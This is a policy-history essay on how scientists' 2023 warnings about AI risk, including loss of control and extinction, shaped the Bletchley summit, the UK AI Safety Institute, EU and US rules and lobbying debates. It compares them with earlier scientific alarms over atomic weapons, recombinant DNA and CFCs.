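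The word "frontier" was new to British policy. Anderljung and his co-authors, some of whom worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had used it for models that might have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Later in July, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft formed the Frontier Model Forum. Focusing on the most capable models had a practical appeal for a government. Training them took so much computing power that only a few companies could do it, so officials could watch those few and leave everyone else alone.

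Sunak made his case to the public on 26 October in a speech at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences (UK government, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023). He warned of chemical and biological weapons, terrorism, cyberattacks, fraud and disinformation. He said that in the most unlikely but extreme cases "humanity could lose control of AI completely", and read out the extinction statement in full, crediting it to "hundreds of the world's leading AI experts". He added that people should not lose sleep over the risk and that some experts thought it would never happen.

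The extinction statement did little to determine which policy a leader chose. Ursula von der Leyen had quoted it six weeks earlier to speed up a binding law. Sunak, quoting the same sentence, said that companies should not be left "marking their own homework" and announced an institute to test their models, but insisted that "the UK's answer is not to rush to regulate". He asked how the government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand.

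### What came out of Bletchley

About 150 people attended the summit on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers had worked during the Second World War. On the first day, 28 countries and the EU agreed the Bletchley Declaration. China and the United States both signed, although some Conservatives had opposed inviting China.

The signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, deliberate or unintentional, but did not mention extinction. They also warned of losing control of such models, in wording that the EU, which had signed the declaration, later repeated in recital 110 of the AI Act.

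On the summit's second day, governments and companies agreed on a plan for testing new models before release. The companies promised to support independent testing but accepted no penalty if they failed to. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) lists bolder ideas that participants postponed to later summits in South Korea and France. One would require developers to prove a model safe before releasing it, which is close to the approval process Gary Marcus had proposed to the US Senate. Another was an "infallible off-switch" for AI in critical infrastructure, which resembles Stuart Russell's kill switch.

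The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, with a mandate to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances. Ritchie and colleagues quote Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who had expected a government testing body to go badly wrong but found that this one moved as fast as a start-up. His praise is better evidence of the institute's skill than of its power, because the institute could test only what companies chose to give it and could not stop a release.

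| | White paper, March 2023 | After Bletchley, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | How people use AI | What the most capable models can do |
| Loss of control | An unlikely risk for officials to monitor | A main topic of the summit |
| Who does the work | Existing regulators | Existing regulators and the AI Safety Institute |
| Testing before release | Not required | Voluntary |
| New law | None at first | None soon |

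Scientists who feared a loss of control therefore gained attention, money and a new institution, but no binding rules. On the day of Sunak's speech, Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) had predicted that the summit would produce only first steps towards an international regulatory framework.

In February 2024 Donelan replied to the public consultation on the government's white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, and called her approach "strongly pro-innovation and pro-safety". The government now expected that every country would eventually want binding requirements on the most capable models, but it still did not propose any. Peter Kyle, Labour's technology spokesman, had called Sunak an "inaction man" after the summit. Labour won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for the handful of companies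 making the most powerful models, and Kyle became technology secretary. A year later Ritchie and colleagues noted that the government had yet to introduce those rules.

### Did fear of extinction cause the change?

The legal scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells wrote on the blog Inforrm in 2023 that claims of an existential threat "seem to have jolted" Sunak into action. Cheung (2025) makes the fuller academic argument in *Generative AI, generating crisis*. She treats ideas as causes of policy, examining how policymakers describe a problem, whom they say they are protecting, and how policy changes when those descriptions change. She finds that the new models set off widespread talk of a threat to humanity, and that British policymakers perceived a crisis and changed their approach in response. She also argues that the ability to set the digital policy agenda is becoming a form of power in its own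 right.

The order of events supports her. Between March and November, loss of control moved from a box in a white paper to the prime minister's main speech on AI, and the taskforce's money moved from capability towards safety. But this method is better at showing that a description and a policy changed together than at showing which caused the other. The government was already looking for an international role after Brexit, and Britain had neither America's AI companies nor the EU's huge market. Loss of control suited that aim because a danger to all humanity calls for an international conference, which Britain could host, while a problem like biased hiring software in Britain calls only for British enforcement. Sunak may well have believed the warnings and also seen that they were useful to him.

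Whether Britain changed its approach also depends on what counts as a change. Cheung is right that the subject and institutions of British policy changed, but the law hardly did, and Donelan's five principles remained advisory.

Ulnicane (2024), in *Governance fix?*, focuses more on what the Bletchley summit left out than on what caused it. She examined three early international efforts on generative AI: the summit, the Hiroshima process that the G7 governments began in May 2023, and reports by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. She judged them by the standards of Responsible Innovation, an approach to technology policy under which society as a whole should steer a technology, officials should consult the public and learn from it, and everyone should ask what the technology is for.

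All three fell short of those standards. Officials talked mostly about managing risk, a small number of developed countries dominated, and the public was expected to adapt. The OECD's *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence* illustrates Ulnicane's point about narrowness, since its findings come from a questionnaire to the G7's own members. She calls the result a "governance fix", by analogy with the "technological fix", in which engineers offer a quick technical answer to a social problem. In a summary of her article, *Governance fix for generative AI?*, she describes the paradox that large numbers of people use the technology while a few experts govern it.

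A meeting called to discuss safety was always likely to fail her demanding standard. Participants at Bletchley did discuss benefits, and Britain and its partners announced £80 million for AI projects in Africa. But her criticism applies to both sides of the scientists' quarrel. Both were discussing how to make AI less harmful, even as they argued over whether extinction or bias deserved more attention, and she wants the public to have a say in which AI systems companies build.

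Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues object to "frontier AI" as a description of the problem. In their view, the term directed attention to what future models might do and to testing before release, and away from who sets the direction of AI development, who controls the means of producing it, and who gains or loses from it. They also judge that the voluntary commitments, non-binding codes and institutes with light powers that governments agreed to were vastly out of step with official rhetoric in the autumn of 2023, when politicians spoke of humanity at a crossroads.

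The mismatch is real, though Sunak had an answer to part of it, since a government that does not understand a technology has a reason to test it before legislating. That answer does not address the questions about power, because officials could ask whether a few companies should control a future model without knowing what it could do. Defining the subject by a model's capabilities also excluded simpler programs, such as those that allocate welfare, which Gebru and her co-signatories had wanted the EU to cover.

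### Civil society at the margin

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners, including the Trades Union Congress, wrote to Sunak that the event had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. They said it was closed and gave a few companies too much influence. Campaigners and researchers organised the AI Fringe, a programme of public events in London that week.

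Others had tried to widen the agenda. In *Seizing the 'AI moment'*, Davies and Birtwistle (2023) advised the government in September on how to make the summit succeed, and listed bias first among the risks. They wrote for the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society.

By that October, the government's priorities were influencing which AI risks researchers covered. Glenster and Gilbert's (2023) Cambridge policy brief, *Generative AI*, left out existential risk, partly because the Frontier AI Taskforce was already working on it, and focused on ordinary firms and public services. They argued that Britain could not realistically lead in building foundation models, because of the cost of the chips and the capital required, so it should aim to lead in using them well. They found that the government combined non-binding principles at home with diplomacy abroad, which left British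 businesses little incentive to use AI responsibly. They also warned that regulators might lack the capacity to enforce their rules or might write contradictory ones, and they called for an AI Bill. Even researchers who set extinction risk aside therefore thought the white paper too weak, and the summit did not address their reasons.

In *AI policymaking as drama*, the academics Powell and McKelvey describe taking part in government consultations on AI in Britain and Canada. They found their role ambivalent because officials gave them a chance to contribute, but hype and the assumption that AI was inevitable dominated the discussion. Two people's accounts can't show how typical this was.

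The organisers replied in their summary of the summit that work on frontier risks and on present harms is "not mutually exclusive", and that governments should tackle present harms with the same energy. The summary records discussion of elections, crime, bias, inequality and market concentration. Before the summit, officials had held meetings with the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and the industry group techUK, though none of these represents workers or the people AI systems are used to judge.

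The reply is logically sound, and the Future of Life Institute had said much the same to Gebru's group, but the government's spending is harder to reconcile with it. Nearly everything the summit produced concerned frontier models, and the AI Safety Institute had £100 million. In February 2024 the government gave existing regulators, who were responsible for dealing with present harms, £10 million to build their AI expertise.

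### Bengio's report and the institute's new name

Yoshua Bengio gained the most lasting position of any scientist who had issued the warnings. At Bletchley, Donelan's department commissioned him to chair a "State of the Science" report on advanced AI, written by leading academics with advice from a panel that the participating countries would nominate. He published an interim version in May 2024, in time for the next summit, in Seoul.

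The first full edition, the International AI Safety Report, came out in January 2025. About 100 experts contributed, and 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD named people to the advisory panel. Governments could comment, but the writers decided the final text, unlike at the climate panel that von der Leyen had taken as her model. The writers reviewed evidence and did not recommend policies.

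The international report that Bengio chaired gave modest space to his own fears. It covered deliberate misuse, malfunctions and wider effects on society, including fake content, biological weapons, bias, copyright, energy use, jobs and market concentration. It described broad agreement that the systems of the time could not cause a loss of control, and wide disagreement about whether systems could do so in the years ahead. Researchers from all three framings could find their subject in the report, though not all of them could at the summit that created it.

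At the Paris summit on 11 February 2025, Britain and the United States declined to sign the closing declaration. Three days later Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that he may have wanted to match the language of Donald Trump's new administration, and they consider the institute's basic aims unchanged. That is true of its work on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but less so of bias. At Bletchley the government had said that the institute would explore all risks, "from social harms including bias and misinformation" to loss of control. When Kyle's department announced the new name, it said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

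The second edition of Bengio's report, in February 2026, narrowed in a similar way. It focused on what it called emerging risks, those that arise at the frontier of AI's capabilities. It dropped the separate sections on bias, copyright and the environment but still covered loss of control. The United States, which had backed the first edition, declined to back this one.

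## How much of the policy response can be credited to the scientists?

Most of the warnings and nearly all of the policies came in the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The product soon had more than 100 million users, which would have both worried researchers and caught officials' attention, so warnings and policies could have increased together even if no official had ever read an open letter. It is impossible to observe 2023 without the scientists' warnings, but one can work out what should have happened if something else was the main cause of the policies, and compare that with the record.

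| If this was the main cause | One would expect |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT's popularity | Governments act soon after the release, even where no famous scientists are campaigning |
| Company lobbying | Rules that companies want go through, and rules they oppose fail |
| Work already under way | Drafts from before the warnings contain the same provisions |
| Donors who paid for advisers and campaigns | Officials with donor-funded advisers do more about the donors' concerns than other officials do |
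| The scientists' warnings | Officials adopt the scientists' particular descriptions and requests after hearing them, including requests that no company supports |

These causes can work together. Scientists also took part in the earlier policy work and in the donor-funded campaigns, so some of the credit is hard to divide.

### The product

The release of ChatGPT explains the timing of the policy response better than the warnings do. Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026) reports that the number of Washington lobbyists working on AI was roughly steady from 2020 to 2022, when it was 1,672, and had passed 6,100 by 2025. Bender, Gebru and Mitchell published their case against ever larger language models in 2021, and the Future of Life Institute had been campaigning since 2014, but the number of lobbyists rose sharply only after ChatGPT became widely known.

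Yearly totals can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of the open letters that followed it four months later. But governments that had little to do with the scientists' campaign moved just as fast. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 31 March 2023 over privacy concerns. Eleven days later, China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI, largely about keeping its output lawful and politically acceptable. It issued final rules in July.

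ChatGPT's popularity is a poor explanation for what officials later said. People who tried it in early 2023 saw invented references and passable essays, but nothing that suggested a machine escaping human control. Yet Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had focused on lost jobs in May, spoke of extinction in July. The product had hardly changed in those ten weeks, but the Center for AI Safety had published its statement, and Bengio and Russell had sent him their testimony.

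### Did the public lead Congress?

A popular product might also influence lawmakers through their voters. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) is the most careful test of that route. Schiff collected texts published from January 2017 to December 2019: 4,895,518 tweets by members of the public with the hashtag "#AI", 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles that mentioned artificial intelligence. He used keyword lists to mark each text as dealing with innovation and the economy, ethics, or international competition, and a text could fall into more than one category.

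He then added up each group's output by week and tested whether a surge in one group's output went with a surge in another's, after allowing for each group's own trend. The table shows how much Congress tweeted in weeks when the public's tweets rose by one standard deviation, a typical-sized swing. The p-value is the probability of seeing a link at least that strong if there were no real link, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

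| Subject | Extra congressional tweets that week | Increase over the usual level | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 1.49 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation and the economy | 0.46 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 0.26 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| International competition | 0.03 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

A surge within the same week doesn't show who moved first, so Schiff also used a model to predict each group's attention from all three groups' attention over the previous two weeks. Public attention came before congressional attention, both for AI in general and for its economic side, and explained 9 to 10 percent of the variation in Congress's overall attention. Congress had no comparable effect on the public. On ethics, public attention did not reliably come first. *The New York Times* had a weaker link with Congress than the public did.

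The finding about ethics is tentative. Members of Congress posted about two tweets a week on the subject, which is very little data, and a 13 percent increase that might be due to chance isn't clearly different from a 20 percent increase that is probably not due to chance. Schiff calls the ethics result borderline in places and warns that none of the links proves cause, since an outside event could have influenced both groups. His sample of the public also consists of people who add "#AI" to their posts, who are likely to be keener on the technology than most voters.

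Schiff also found that the share of Congress's AI tweets that were about ethics rose from almost none to about half in three years, while the public's share rose only from 5 or 6 percent to 8. Members of Congress must therefore have been getting their interest in ethics from somewhere other than the public. Researchers and campaigners are plausible sources, but Schiff did not track them separately.

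The study's data stop almost three years before ChatGPT, when few people had used a capable chatbot, and none of its three subjects is extinction. It therefore can't show what moved Congress in 2023. It still gives a reason not to assume that a frightened public pushed Congress to act on the scientists' warnings, as do the small effects in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with extinction headlines.

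### What makes a legislator pay attention?

Scientists can also approach lawmakers directly. In an experiment reported in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices across the United States in late 2021. They randomly assigned each office to receive one of six versions. Some offices received a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial-recognition error. Others received expert information with a fact sheet, and a control group received only a description of the think tank. Each type of email had two versions, one stressing economic and international competition and the other stressing ethics.

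Expert information raised engagement by 28 percent relative to the control group, and stories raised it by 34 percent, a difference too small to matter. According to Schiff and Schiff's summary, an office counted as engaged if somebody clicked on the fact sheet or story, clicked to register for an online seminar that December, or attended it.

A click on a link shows that an aide was curious, but not that a senator's mind changed, and the researchers did not track votes. Still, the emails about ethics did as well as those about the economy, whatever the legislator's party, so lawmakers are open to ethical arguments that reach them directly. Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI engaged more than others, which suggests that outsiders have the most to gain early, before a legislature has experience with the subject. The results also help to explain why Hinton's departure from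 Google was so effective, since a famous scientist who leaves his job to warn about his life's work offers both expertise and a story.

### Work already under way

Much of the policy began before ChatGPT's release and the letters. The EU's member governments adopted their section on general-purpose AI within a week of the release, and the White House had already published its Blueprint. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026) reports that American states considered over 150 pieces of legislation on AI and algorithms from 2019 to 2022. According to Fudan University, ChatGPT's rise during the final negotiations made general-purpose models an unavoidable subject in the AI Act. That is a fair explanation of the urgency, but officials had been arguing over the subject since about the end of 2021.

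This explanation accounts for most of what governments did about present harms. It means the warnings of 2023 deserve less credit, but scientists still deserve some, because people such as Alondra Nelson and Suresh Venkatasubramanian had done some of the earlier work at the White House.

Policy work already under way accounts for much less of what governments did about the risk of losing control of AI, which the EU's early drafts and the British white paper barely mentioned. By the time governments had made rules and set up institutes for the most powerful models, scientists, donors and companies had all taken up the issue.

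### Advisers whom donors paid for

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the findings in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators working with Chuck Schumer on AI, each had a fellow handling AI or something close to it. Blumenthal's fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Critics in Politico's report feared that the fellows' backers would steer Congress towards distant risks and away from rules that would bind companies immediately. The arrangement was legal under a 1970 law that lets non-profits pay the salaries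 of people working in government.

The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which gives technical specialists about ten weeks of part-time training, lets them and the host offices choose one another, and then pays them for a year or two. That November, its director, Remco Zwetsloot, answered the criticism in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Open Philanthropy had incubated the programme and given almost $3 million for the 2022 class, but he said he had run it independently from the start. He also said Horizon took no policy positions and refused money from donors who wanted particular policy outcomes. Fellows and their hosts set their own agenda, and some former employees of AI companies were quite critical of those companies.

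Zwetsloot's reply addresses instructions but not selection. A donor who cares about one kind of risk does not need to instruct anyone if the programme attracts people who already share the concern. A staff position also brings considerable influence. In experiments in two American state legislatures, policy information influenced lawmakers' public positions when a legislative staffer supplied it, but had no detectable effect when a lobbyist supplied the same information.

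The senators' later actions fit the donor explanation poorly. If the fellows influenced the senators, they did not lead them all to the same policy. The roadmap that Heinrich, Rounds and Young produced with Schumer proposed neither licences nor a new agency. Blumenthal did propose licences, but he had heard the case for them in a public hearing.

The better case for donor influence concerns the White House. Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a large research organisation, claimed at an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's work had informed White House action on AI that month, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Politico reported in December that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. Matheny may have exaggerated RAND's importance to his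 own staff, as he had reason to do. But President Joe Biden's executive order did include technical details, such as tests for self-copying and checks on synthetic DNA, that specialists usually write rather than famous scientists.

Donors also paid for some of the scientists' platforms. Matsakis (2023) reported in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* that Open Philanthropy had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI. The recipients included the Center for AI Safety, which registered its first federal lobbyist that autumn. Several of the other groups Matsakis described started work only in August or later, too late to affect the hearings in May and July.

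Open Philanthropy had also supported Russell's research centre at Berkeley since 2016 and given Bengio's institute in Montreal a grant for safety research in 2017. These grants don't show that the money bought their opinions. Russell was warning about uncontrollable machines before the grants, and Bengio continued to think the danger remote for more than five years after his. The donors had spent money for years before 2023 with little effect on lawmakers, but by then they had a set of organisations ready to collect signatures, draft text and answer questions when officials became interested.

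### Lobbying by companies

Companies had many more people in Washington than the donors did. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, cites a count in which the number of lobbyists working on AI rose by 120 percent in 2023, with industry hiring 85 percent of them. In Brussels, industry accounted for 77 percent of the AI meetings that senior Commission officials registered that year. The technology industry's spending on lobbying in the EU has since reached €151 million a year, according to TechCentral.ie.

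Lobbying better explains what governments left out than what they adopted. Congress enacted none of the licences or agencies that scientists asked for. In the EU, Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* reports that two campaign groups found large companies had pressed the Commission to weaken the code of practice for general-purpose models. Companies had less success against the AI Act's duties on developers, which stayed in the law despite an attempt by France, Germany and Italy to replace them with codes of conduct.

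### Did talk of extinction serve the largest companies?

Many critics accused the companies of wanting the public to fear extinction because frightened governments would license AI, which would protect the leading firms. Andrew Ng told the *Australian Financial Review* in October 2023 that some large companies were spreading this fear because they did not want to compete with freely available models.

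The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that established firms often welcome regulation because it keeps newcomers out. For example, if a licence cost $5 million a year in audits and staff, a company with sales of $1 billion would spend half a percent of its sales on it, while a start-up with sales of $10 million would spend half. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds that lawmakers who hurry to protect the public from a frightening technology are especially vulnerable to this kind of industry influence in AI, where a few rich companies know far more than their regulators. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that such influence need not be corrupt, since an agency can drift towards the industry's view simply because it depends on the industry's experts.

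Events in 2023 gave the critics some support. Altman both signed the extinction statement and asked the Senate to require licences, an idea Microsoft's president also endorsed.

Hinton replied to Ng on Twitter that he had left Google so that he could talk freely about the threat, which is hard to reconcile with a plot by large companies. The companies also disagreed with one another. Meta's leaders attacked the talk of extinction, and Altman told senators that new rules should not hold back small firms or open-source developers.

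California's SB 1047, a 2024 safety bill, was a cleaner test of the claim that the largest AI companies were using the fear of catastrophe to obtain regulation. Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported the bill, and the Center for AI Safety's campaigning arm co-sponsored it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, which is evidence against that claim.

Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 policy experts about industry influence in early 2024, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Most feared that companies would bring about weak rules or none. Only three mentioned that companies might use rules against competitors, and two of them doubted that this applied. One reasoned that AI companies were not yet profitable, and the other that billion-dollar training runs keep newcomers out even without regulation. Most of the 17 did not think that companies had already captured American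 policy on general-purpose AI. The sample is small, and the researchers found some of the experts through their own contacts, though they looked for people with different politics.

Research from 2026 points the same way. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues, including William Agnew, who had tested Galactica's filters in 2022, coded 100 news articles for 27 methods by which companies influence or escape regulation. They found 249 instances. The arguments that most often accompanied these methods were that regulation stifles innovation, in 16 articles, and that it is red tape, in 15. Companies that argue this way want fewer rules, not licences. The study can't show how common capture is, because the researchers picked a quarter of the articles from their own collection and took the rest from Reuters coverage around three summits. In 35 articles, the two readers'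 initial labels had no method in common, and they settled the labels by discussion.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, studied the written comments that American agencies must invite before they make rules. In 2,664 comments on 40 AI proposals and requests for information, businesses supplied less evidence than others in comments of the same length. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. Tran and colleagues conclude that the comments alone show little sign of companies overwhelming regulators with information. However, they couldn't observe private meetings, and companies with easy access to officials may not need to cite evidence in written comments.

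Since then, companies and investors have also put money into electing opponents of strict rules. TechCentral.ie reports that Leading the Future, a campaign whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, assembled $100 million to support AI-friendly candidates in the 2026 midterm elections.

The accusation about licences is weak, because no government adopted them and the largest companies fought the nearest thing to them. A milder version of the complaint holds up better. Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, objected that governments and corporations dominated the talk of safety, and that such talk could make exploitative AI look respectable. Attention to future models favoured the people who had built the current ones, since they were the obvious experts to consult. Some of Wei's experts feared that the companies' voluntary commitments were setting the agenda for regulation, and part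 of the list of dangers that companies accepted at the White House ended up in the EU's AI Act.

Companies can also influence policy through scientists on both sides of the argument. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that a large majority of academic computer scientists have at some point worked for, or taken money from, the biggest technology companies. It also reports that a well-known call for evidence-based AI policy did not disclose the business ties of five of its 17 signatories, one of whom was Meta's head of AI research.

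### A judgement on each sign of influence

The scientists deserve most of the credit for their words appearing in policy statements. Ursula von der Leyen and Rishi Sunak read out the extinction statement, and members of the European Parliament cited the pause letter. ChatGPT's popularity can't explain why leaders quoted a sentence that scientists had signed, although donors funded the organisation that published it. But officials can quote a warning without changing policy. Tran and colleagues cite a study by Love of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of the agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text.

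The scientists also had a large influence over whom officials consulted, though some had much more than others. ChatGPT prompted the Senate to hold hearings on AI, and Marcus, Bengio and Russell were invited to testify because of their scientific standing. Bengio went on to lead an international report. Company executives had at least as much access as these scientists, while Gebru and Bender, who had warned about the technology first, had much less.

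The scientists share the credit for bills and official plans with others. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework included requests that others had also made, and left out those that only scientists made, such as joint international laboratories and a compulsory kill switch. SB 1047 is the best American example of the scientists' influence, because legislators passed it with a shutdown requirement over the objections of the largest companies, but a donor-funded group had also helped to promote it.

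The scientists' 2023 warnings had a small effect on binding rules, mostly on their wording. The EU would very probably have regulated general-purpose models without them, since work on the AI Act had begun in 2021, but the Act would have been much less likely to mention a loss of human control. Biden's reporting rules for the largest models reflected the same worry, but Trump later revoked them. Among binding rules, the scientists have the strongest claim to credit for California's SB 53, the milder law that followed the veto of SB 1047.

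## How does this compare with scientists' warnings about earlier technologies?

Scientists helped get AI's dangers onto government agendas within months, but they had little effect on binding rules. Whether that is a poor result depends on what scientists' warnings usually achieve. Researchers raised alarms about atomic weapons in 1945, gene splicing in 1973, the ozone layer in 1974 and the climate in 1988, and people who warned about AI often cited these cases.

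### The atomic scientists

In June 1945, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago wrote a secret report on the atomic bomb, which the American public did not know existed. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) warned the War Department that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself. Foreign scientists already knew the basic physics, so other countries might catch up in three or four years. (The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after Hiroshima.) A larger stockpile would give little protection against an enemy who struck first. Without an international agreement, the country's only defence would be to scatter its industry and people so widely that no 500 square miles were worth destroying.

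Franck's group therefore advised against bombing a Japanese city without warning, because other countries would then not trust the United States to help abolish the weapon. They proposed a demonstration on a desert or barren island instead, in front of representatives of the United Nations. To control the weapon later, they suggested rationing uranium ore, or letting countries mine it freely while inspectors accounted for every pound.

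Warning the government in secret failed. Five days later, four physicists advising the War Department, including Robert Oppenheimer, reported that they could not propose a demonstration likely to end the war. American airmen bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

Once the bomb was public, the scientists could speak to Congress and the press. In October, President Harry Truman backed a bill from Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson that would have let military officers run a new atomic commission and imposed long prison terms for sharing information. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, May at first allowed one day of hearings, mostly for witnesses close to the War Department. Scientists from the project's laboratories objected and formed a federation with a small office and one secretary. The League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and a large union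 federation supported them. Garisto, writing for the American Physical Society, reports that the four main laboratories sent representatives to Washington to meet senators three times a week.

Truman dropped the bill before the end of November. In December Senator Brien McMahon introduced another, and on 1 August 1946 Truman signed it as the Atomic Energy Act, which put five civilian commissioners in charge.

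The movement's two aims besides civilian control were free exchange of scientific knowledge and international control of the bomb, and the scientists achieved neither. According to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, McMahon's bill at first reflected the scientists' views. But after news of a Soviet spy ring broke in February 1946, Congress tightened the secrecy rules. The final Act made most information about nuclear weapons secret by default and ended cooperation even with Britain. The Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control. The first treaty to restrict nuclear weapons, a ban on testing them in the air, in space and under water, came in 1963.

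The scientists won when they had a specific bill to defeat and an alternative that Congress could pass instead. Timnit Gebru and her co-signatories were in a similar position in Brussels in April 2023, when Parliament was still amending the AI Act. There was no comparable bill in Washington that spring.

### Recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, was planning to combine bacterial genes with those of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, telephoned to object that the result might multiply in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg postponed that part of the work. Fredrickson, who directed the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) when it wrote its rules for recombinant DNA research, describes these events in detail in *Asilomar and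 Recombinant DNA* (1991).

By the summer of 1973, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had put spliced genes for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*. Boyer described the method at a conference in New Hampshire that June. Two participants asked the chairs to schedule a discussion of the dangers, and on the last morning those still present voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences. Singer and Soll (1973) warned the Academy's president that scientists might eventually create viruses "with biological activity of unpredictable nature", but asked only for a committee to study the problem.

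The Academy turned to Berg, who gathered six colleagues at MIT for one day in April 1974. One of them, Norton Zinder, said that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do the experiments. In July Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment:

- giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that such bacteria did not already have;
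- joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria or as part of another virus.

They also asked researchers to think carefully before putting other animal DNA into bacteria, asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting of scientists early the next year. They acknowledged that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

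That meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, with about 150 scientists and 16 journalists. On the third evening, a group of lawyers explained what might happen if a laboratory worker fell ill, and suggested that the labour secretary might end up setting the rules for research. Fredrickson writes that this made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves. The organisers spent the night drafting a statement, and the next morning the participants voted overwhelmingly to resume the paused work with safeguards. Four or five people opposed the final statement, including Cohen and James Watson, who had both signed the 1974 letter.

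The next day an NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the full guidelines, which the NIH issued in July 1976. They matched each class of experiment with a level of physical protection, from ordinary good practice to airlocks and showers on leaving. They also set levels of biological protection, requiring scientists doing riskier work to use weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

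Congress then took up the subject, and Senator Edward Kennedy proposed a federal commission that would license laboratories, send inspectors and fine violators up to $10,000 a day, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. Under the Senate bill, six of the commission's 11 members would not be biologists. Fields's *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* reports that many researchers had asked Congress that spring for uniform national rules, but did not want the ones in this bill. By then, new findings had persuaded several of the scientists who first raised the alarm that the work was safe. Sullivan's *Legislative the Laboratories* describes their intensive effort to prevent the strictest provisions.

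None of the bills became law. The NIH guidelines applied only to recipients of NIH funding, and Time's *Doomsday* (1977) noted that industry laboratories were still unregulated. Some cities went further, including Cambridge, Massachusetts, which passed its own ordinance in February 1977 after a citizens' board heard 75 hours of testimony.

The epidemics feared from recombinant DNA research never happened. In *The recombinant DNA controversy*, Berg and Singer (1995) reported that millions of experiments had produced no documented hazard to public health, and they concluded that the colleagues who had seen no risk at all had been right.

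### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were the gases in spray cans and refrigerators in the early 1970s. They were popular because they don't burn, poison people or react with much. In a paper in *Nature* in June 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out what becomes of a gas that reacts with nothing. It drifts up for years until it reaches the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light breaks it apart and releases chlorine. Chlorine then attacks ozone, the form of oxygen that shields the ground from most of that light:

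Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can react with ozone again, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Less ozone would mean more skin cancer.

Few people noticed the paper. In September Molina and Rowland held a press conference at a meeting of the American Chemical Society and called for an end to the use of CFCs in spray cans. The manufacturers correctly replied that nobody had observed any loss of ozone. DuPont, the largest, promised in newspaper advertisements to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs harmed health.

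American shoppers began buying fewer spray cans, and one large manufacturer gave up CFCs in 1975. The National Academy of Sciences broadly supported the theory that CFCs deplete the ozone layer in 1976, and in March 1978 federal regulators banned CFCs in nearly all spray cans. Substitutes for aerosols were cheap and already on sale. Replacing CFCs in refrigeration was harder, and the rules for it stalled for almost a decade.

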